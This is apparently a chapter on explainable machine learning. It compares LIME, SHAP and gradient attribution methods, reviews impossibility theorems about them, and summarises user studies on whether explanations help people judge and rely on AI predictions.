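Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, describe LIME, KernelSHAP and six other methods as local approximations. Each method looks for the simple model g that best matches the black box f around the input x₀:

g* = argmin over g in G of E[ ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) ]

Here G is the family of simple models, ξ is a random change to the input, and ℓ is g's error on the changed input. The distribution of ξ defines the neighbourhood. In this scheme, LIME and KernelSHAP differ only in their kernels.

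Han and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem for such approximations. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any model in G can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least d. The proof constructs this other neighbourhood to include the input where the explanation fits worst.

For the small model, d is 4, because every weighted sum is off by at least 4 for some on/off pattern. The table shows how three surrogates from earlier divide up their errors:

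| Surrogate | Error with all features on | Largest error with one feature off | Error with all features off |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, very narrow kernel | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| LIME, equal weights | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| KernelSHAP | 0 | 8 | 0 |

The surrogate fitted with the narrow kernel predicts the effect of one change perfectly, but it is useless for predicting the output when every feature is off. KernelSHAP matches the model when all features are on and when all are off, but not when only some are on. Which surrogate is best therefore depends on which inputs matter. The theorem doesn't make every explanation bad in practice, however, because the neighbourhood where an explanation fails may be one that nobody cares about.

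The framework also explains a split that Krishna and colleagues found among the gradient-based methods. Plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed with gradients multiplied by the input, but the two groups disagreed with each other. For a linear model with a weight of 10 on a feature whose value is 0.5, the first group gives 10 and the second gives 5. LIME and KernelSHAP also give 5 if they set absent features to 0. LIME and KernelSHAP should therefore agree exactly on a linear model if they share a removal rule.

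For the same reason, a removal test can only partly settle a dispute between methods. Han and colleagues explained a neural network that predicts life expectancy, then altered the features each method ranked lowest, which should change the output very little. LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients did best when the researchers replaced those features with zeros, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best with added random noise. Each method did best when the test altered inputs in the same way as the neighbourhood that method uses.

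### Questions that SHAP scores cannot answer

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, without further assumptions about the model, no rule for reading SHAP values can reliably determine how the output would respond to a change in a feature. Many users nevertheless read a positive value as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output, and a value near zero as a sign that the output doesn't respond to it.

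A model with a single feature, income, shows why. Half of the background applicants earn 20,000 and get an output of 4. The other half earn 80,000 and get 8, so the average output is 6. An applicant who earns 50,000 gets an output of 10. With only one feature, the SHAP value is the prediction minus the average, which is +4. This calculation uses the model's output at only three incomes, so the SHAP value would be +4 whether the output was rising or falling around 50,000. If the output at 80,000 were 20 instead of 8, the average would be 12 and the SHAP value would be −2, even if the outputs around 50,000 stayed the same.

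The general theorem covers every method that satisfies completeness, which is another name for Shapley's efficiency axiom, and linearity. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP with marginal removal and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional removal but do not prove one. The theorem does not cover LIME, plain gradients or SmoothGrad.

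The theorem also requires that the feature take more than a few values and that the background data include values outside the neighbourhood in question. The family of possible models must be flexible enough to combine any local behaviour of interest with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks with ReLU units easily meet this last condition.

Suppose a user wants to tell models in which a feature raises the output from models in which it lowers it. Specificity is the lowest chance of a correct answer over all models of the first kind, and sensitivity is the lowest chance over all models of the second kind. The theorem states that, for any rule that uses only the scores,

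specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

A coin flip gives a total of 1, with 0.5 for each. SHAP scores are therefore not guaranteed to beat guessing, either at finding which way to move a feature or at checking whether the output responds to it.

This is a worst-case result, and trained models may behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this with a simple family of models, f = ax² − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, if x averages 0 over the background data and x² averages between 1/2 and 1, the SHAP value and the slope have opposite signs at least 28% of the time.

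They also trained neural networks on five tables and three sets of images, ten networks for each dataset. To find the right answers, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. LIME, gradients and SmoothGrad did much better than that on some of the tables, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The LIME package may not do as well as LIME did here, because the researchers sampled only close to the input, while the package by default samples across the whole training range for tables.

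Bilodeau and colleagues give a medical example in which the difference could matter. Ruishan Liu and colleagues used Shapley values to judge the eligibility rules of cancer trials, and concluded that rules with values near zero didn't affect the measure of survival. A value near zero doesn't show this, since effects in opposite directions can cancel. But the theorem may not cover this case, because a trial either applies a rule or doesn't.

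Gradients describe the effect of a small enough change, but they too require assumptions for larger changes. According to *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025), if the model could be any polynomial, its gradient at one point places no limit on its decisions elsewhere. The gradient becomes informative if there are limits on how steep the model is and how quickly its slope changes.

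A more direct solution is to change the feature and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many random trials this takes if the output can't change faster than a known rate L. To detect a change in output of at least ε when one feature moves by up to δ, n trials succeed with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five trials give a 92% chance of success. Varying ten features together takes about 20,000 trials to reach the same chance, so direct testing is practical for a precise question but not for an open-ended search.

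### Averaging explanations

One response to disagreement is to combine the explanations. This helps when they estimate the same quantity with independent errors, as repeated LIME runs with different random seeds do, but it makes less sense for LIME and SHAP, whose scores measure different things. In the loan example, averaging the two scores for the bankruptcy gives −0.025, which would make the bankruptcy look unimportant even though the two methods strongly disagree about it. In the small model, averaging the narrow-kernel LIME score for A with its SHAP score gives 8, which is neither the effect of removing A nor its share of the prediction.

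*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proposes instead to average SHAP values over an ensemble of models and report ties between interchangeable features. It argues that when features are collinear, no ranking from a single trained model can be faithful, stable under retraining and complete (free of ties) all at once. In the small example, some training runs might use D and others its copy E, so the ensemble would rank them equal. This is useful to a scientist who wants to know what the data support. But a rejected applicant needs an explanation of the one model that made the decision, and for that model the tie between D and E would be wrong.

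Explanations can also change with the model for reasons other than collinearity. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) used SHAP to explain models from different families whose predictions agreed, and found that their attributions still differed. An analyst who sees two conflicting explanations should therefore first check that they describe the same model.

### Training models for agreement

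Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, change the model instead of the explanations. They train neural networks to reduce a combined loss:

(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × disagreement between two explanations

The two explanations are plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, because methods used in training must be differentiable. A larger λ puts more weight on agreement. With λ = 0.5 on California house prices, the pairwise rank agreement between these two methods rose from 87% to 96% on new data. Agreement also rose between methods not used in training, such as LIME and SmoothGrad, where it went from 56% to 79%. LIME and SHAP agreed more on all three datasets as λ increased. The networks lost some accuracy, less than two percentage points in one example, but still beat logistic regression.

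This is probably because the penalty makes the network closer to linear, which leaves less for the methods to disagree about. The small model shows the trade-off between agreement and accuracy. LIME at every kernel width and SHAP with absent features set to 0 give the same ranking for the model's best linear approximation, −3 + 3A + 3B + 3C + 5D. But the approximation's average squared error is 9, because it no longer contains the product.

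This approach can suit a developer willing to give up a little accuracy for a model that is easier to summarise, but it can't help an auditor explain a model already in use. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that more consensus does not in itself make a model more interpretable.

### Choosing the method by the question

Both theoretical frameworks support a third response, deciding what the explanation is for and then picking the method that suits that purpose. SHAP is suited to dividing the gap between a prediction and a chosen reference among the features. Rerunning the model is better than either method for finding out what one specific change would do. LIME with a narrow kernel, or a gradient where one is available, can summarise how the output responds to small changes.

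Han and colleagues propose a more formal rule: if the black box is itself a simple model of the kind being fitted, the method should recover it exactly. For continuous data, this favours gradients and SmoothGrad over LIME and KernelSHAP. The first two recover a linear model's weights, while LIME and KernelSHAP recover the weights multiplied by the input. For yes/no data, the rule favours LIME and KernelSHAP. But it assumes that the user wants weights. A loan applicant who asks how much their income contributed to a decision may want the weight multiplied by their income.

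Choosing the method that fits the question resolves more disagreements than averaging the scores does, because it treats them as measures of different things. But a lender can still abuse this approach by running several methods and then wording its question to fit the most flattering result. The choice is more credible if the lender commits to it before seeing any scores.

### Why agreement is not proof

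*XALIGN* treats agreement between methods as evidence that an explanation is not an artefact of one technique, but acknowledges that agreement doesn't show the learned relationship to be correct or causal. This evidence is stronger when the methods differ more. KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP both compute Shapley values, so agreement between them is less informative than agreement between either one and LIME.

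LIME and SHAP can give identical scores that are still misleading. For the earlier model f = 12AB − 6A, SHAP and LIME with equal weights both give A a score of 0 and B a score of 6, even though the output depends on A.

LIME and SHAP can also agree because both pick up the model's odd behaviour on altered inputs that never occur in the data. An analyst can test a shared explanation with one extra query to the model, by switching off a feature that both methods score near zero.

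## Whether the explanations help people

LIME and SHAP explanations are meant for people to read, so researchers have also tested them on people. According to the review *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), user studies typically measure how well people do a task, how well they know when to trust the model, or how much they report understanding and trusting it. Success on one measure doesn't guarantee success on another. A loan officer may like a SHAP chart but be unable to predict how the model would treat the next applicant. If the model is often wrong, the officer may also learn to predict it accurately and still approve the wrong loans.

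### Choosing and repairing a classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues ran two user studies of LIME on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. The first study used two versions of the newsgroup classifier, one trained on the original messages and the other trained after the researchers had removed many misleading words by hand. The original version did better on held-out messages (94.0% against 88.6%) but worse on new web pages (57.3% against 69.0%). Participants compared the two classifiers' explanations of six messages, each explanation showing up to six words, and then picked the classifier they expected to do better in the real world.

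About 100 people took part in each condition. They were good at picking the better classifier in every condition, and did best with LIME explanations of messages chosen by SP-LIME. The other explanations came from a simpler method that removes words one at a time. No group saw the messages without explanations, so we can't tell from this study how much the explanations helped.

In the second study, ten participants read explanations from the worse classifier and marked words to delete. The researchers retrained a classifier for each participant, passed each one to five new people, and repeated this once more to produce 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages rose after about 11 minutes of human work per classifier. The explanations therefore had a practical benefit for people with no training in machine learning, and the result is some evidence that the deleted words mattered to the classifier.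 But no group used a plain list of the words most strongly associated with each class, which might have worked as well.

### Noticing the snow

In the best-known LIME study, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. They used 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier learned to label an animal a wolf if the photograph had snow or a light background.

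The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. They first saw ten predictions without explanations, including two mistakes, and then the same ten with LIME's explanations:

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

No group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, so the second look may account for some of the change. The study also didn't test a good classifier, so it can't show whether explanations would lower trust in a good one too.

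The experiment also did not test whether the explanations were faithful. Participants had no way to check whether the classifier used the highlighted snow, and a false explanation that highlighted snow would probably have convinced them too. The same is true of the word studies, where people judged words by their relevance to religion.

### Matching intuitions about credit

Lundberg and Lee asked Mechanical Turk workers to divide credit for an outcome among its causes, then compared the most common answer with the scores from LIME, SHAP and DeepLIFT. Thirty people divided a sickness score of 2 between a patient's two symptoms, fever and cough. Another 52 divided a $5 profit among three men who had answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, knowing that the profit in dollars equalled the highest number of correct answers. The workers' answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with the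 other methods.

The sickness example is weak evidence for the Shapley formula. Fever and cough have the same role, so any rule that treats them alike and gives scores that add up to 2 assigns 1 to each. The profit example is a harder test. Either of the first two men could have earned the first $4 alone, so Shapley values split that amount equally between them and give the fifth dollar to the first man, for shares of $3, $2 and $0.

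Both examples test whether people find SHAP's division fair when they already know the rule. People who use SHAP on a black box don't know the rule, and the study can't show whether the scores would help them learn it.

### Predicting what a model will do

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its output for a new input. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with 32 students and two neural networks, one that classified film reviews and one that predicted income from census records. In one test, students studied 16 examples and predicted the model's output for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and made the predictions again. In the other, they predicted the model's output for an altered input, first without and then with an explanation of its output for the original input.

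The first round served as the control. Hase and Bansal also used equal numbers of correct and incorrect model predictions, so that students couldn't succeed by guessing the true answer. On the census data, LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 20. On film reviews, the gain was 1.0 point, with an interval from about −9 to 11.

The census result is encouraging but uncertain. It was the only significant result among ten combinations of method and dataset. If no method had any effect, there would be roughly a 13% chance of at least one result this strong. A combined explanation that included LIME improved accuracy on the census data by only 0.3 points.

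The model classified one film review as positive, but changed its answer when three words were replaced, including "human" with "devoid". LIME's explanation of the original review gave no sign that this would happen. It listed all three of the original words, but gave each a weight below 0.04, compared with a baseline of 0.91. An explanation of the original review also can't give the effect of a word that isn't in it, such as "devoid". Across all the methods, students gave only 7 correct answers out of 13 after seeing the explanations.

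Even exact SHAP scores can mislead a careful reader in this kind of task, because a feature's score can differ from the effect of switching that feature off, as it did in the small model.

*Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) describes a related study by Arora and colleagues. Participants edited hotel reviews to make a language model less confident in its classification, while keeping the meaning clear to human readers. LIME didn't help them, but the coefficients of a single linear model trained to imitate the language model did. This may be because those coefficients also cover words that aren't in the review, which shows participants what to add.

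Hase and Bansal's students rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. LIME got the highest average rating of the five methods on both datasets, including the film reviews, where it barely helped. Higher ratings did not reliably go with more correct answers, although the data can't rule out a modest link.

### How data scientists read SHAP plots

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists use explanation tools on census data with planted faults. Five used SHAP with boosted trees, and six used a generalised additive model (GAM), a readable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature. The researchers had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average, as careless handling of missing values might do. The model therefore predicted unusually high incomes for people aged 38.

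Only 4 of the 11 expressed any suspicion about this. Three noticed a problem with education, which appeared in two columns, splitting its importance between them. Participants identified 2.5 of the six issues on average, yet rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One SHAP user ran a statistical test on age, found that it matched the plot and concluded, "All's good!" But the match showed only that the model had learned the fault in the data, which a reader can miss even when the plot represents the model accurately.

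Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw plots with rearranged feature names, which made the least important features appear the most important. These participants were, sensibly, less confident in the model. But they were no less confident that the explanations were reasonable, and their ratings of the model's readiness for deployment did not differ significantly from those of the other participants. Across all conditions, about two thirds rated the model highly for deployment. Many relied on intuition or on the mere existence of the plots.

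SHAP users also answered factual questions about their plots less accurately than GAM users, and found the work more demanding. The two groups saw different models, so the SHAP scores may not be the only cause. The survey had no group without plots, so it can't show that SHAP made people more willing to deploy a model than they would have been without it.

### Fraud analysts at work

In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues tested LIME and SHAP with three professional fraud analysts, who reviewed payments that a deployed model was unsure about. Half of the payments were fraudulent, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

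| Information shown | Decisions | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data | 200 | 62.0% | 59.5 seconds |
| Data and model score | 200 | 51.0% | 44.6 seconds |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 50.3 seconds |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 45.7 seconds |

Adding the score made the analysts faster but less accurate. LIME and SHAP seemed to recover most of the lost accuracy, but neither gain over the score alone was statistically significant. The researchers had chosen the sample size to detect differences of about 15 points, so they could easily have missed a real gain of 8 or 9. The analysts also went through the stages in a fixed order, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results. With only three analysts, one person's habits matter a lot.

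The analysts found LIME less helpful than SHAP for deciding quickly, perhaps because LIME's explanations were repetitive, with one feature appearing in 89.7% of them. But accuracy was almost the same with both methods. On a small set of shared cases, the analysts agreed with one another more often with LIME (84.6% of the time) than with SHAP (64.1%).

Jesus and colleagues had no group that received made-up explanations. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) describes an experiment that also used three fraud analysts but included explanations from an ad hoc method. This control is valuable because if the ad hoc explanations helped just as much, the benefit couldn't come from the accuracy of LIME's or SHAP's scores.

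### When the AI is wrong

More recent studies measure whether people follow good advice and reject bad advice. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analysed decisions by 283 people who predicted whether university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. One group got no explanation. The others got highlighted data, a bar chart of SHAP values or a written text presenting SHAP values.

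Across all groups, participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, about the same as the AI's 73%. These figures include participants who were given no explanations, so they don't show that explanations helped. When the AI disagreed with a participant's first choice, the participant switched 48% of the time if the AI was right and 34% if it was wrong.

Text explanations were the most persuasive format for people with no experience of AI. These people switched to the AI's answer in 76.7% of cases when it was right and 73.3% when it was wrong, so the text hardly helped them tell good advice from bad. People with AI experience did better with text, switching in 51.1% of cases when the AI was right and 36.9% when it was wrong. With bar charts, however, even they switched slightly more often when the AI was wrong (59.0%) than when it was right (53.0%).

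Many participants didn't read the explanations closely. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one explanation, and 87% of the people shown that explanation didn't follow the instruction. The AI had agreed with everyone's first choice on that decision, and people generally spent about half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with them.

The analysis was exploratory, and the breakdown by experience is only descriptive. The chart and text groups also used a different AI from the group with no explanation, so comparing them with that group doesn't isolate the effect of SHAP.

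Two 2026 experiments found that explanations can persuade people without making their decisions more accurate, although the evidence concerns explanations in general rather than LIME or SHAP. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants' accuracy was 37.0% unaided, 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and 48.8% after they also saw an explanation. Their confidence still rose after they saw the explanation. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared predictions alone with explanations written by a language model at three levels of persuasiveness. People followed the AI more often when they got neutral or mildly persuasive explanations, but the type of explanation had no significant effect on accuracy. The most extreme explanations seemed somewhat less persuasive.

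### Why faithful explanations can fail and persuasive ones can harm

A faithful attribution describes how the model reached its output, even if that output is wrong. Suppose SHAP correctly reports that an applicant's debt raised the predicted risk of default. A loan officer who knows that the applicant has just repaid the debt can spot the mistake, but an officer with only the model's data may have no reason to doubt the prediction, however accurate the explanation. In the husky study, participants could use the explanations because they already knew that snow doesn't make an animal a wolf.

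The harm from a persuasive explanation depends on how often the AI is right when it disagrees with the person. If that share is q, then for a yes/no decision

accuracy in disagreements = q × (switching rate when the AI is right) + (1 − q) × (1 − switching rate when the AI is wrong).

The table applies this formula to Spillner and colleagues' switching rates for texts, assuming that the rates stay the same as q changes:

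| AI right in disagreements | People without AI experience | People with AI experience | Always following the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41.7% | 59.5% | 30% |
| 50% | 51.7% | 57.1% | 50% |
| 80% | 66.7% | 53.5% | 80% |

The easily persuaded group does better than the sceptical one when the AI is reliable, so a study that used only a reliable AI could make persuasive explanations look helpful. When the AI is unreliable, the same readiness to switch to its answer leads to many more mistakes. Organisations often keep a person in the process to catch the AI's errors, but someone who switches about three quarters of the time, whether the AI is right or wrong, will rarely catch them.
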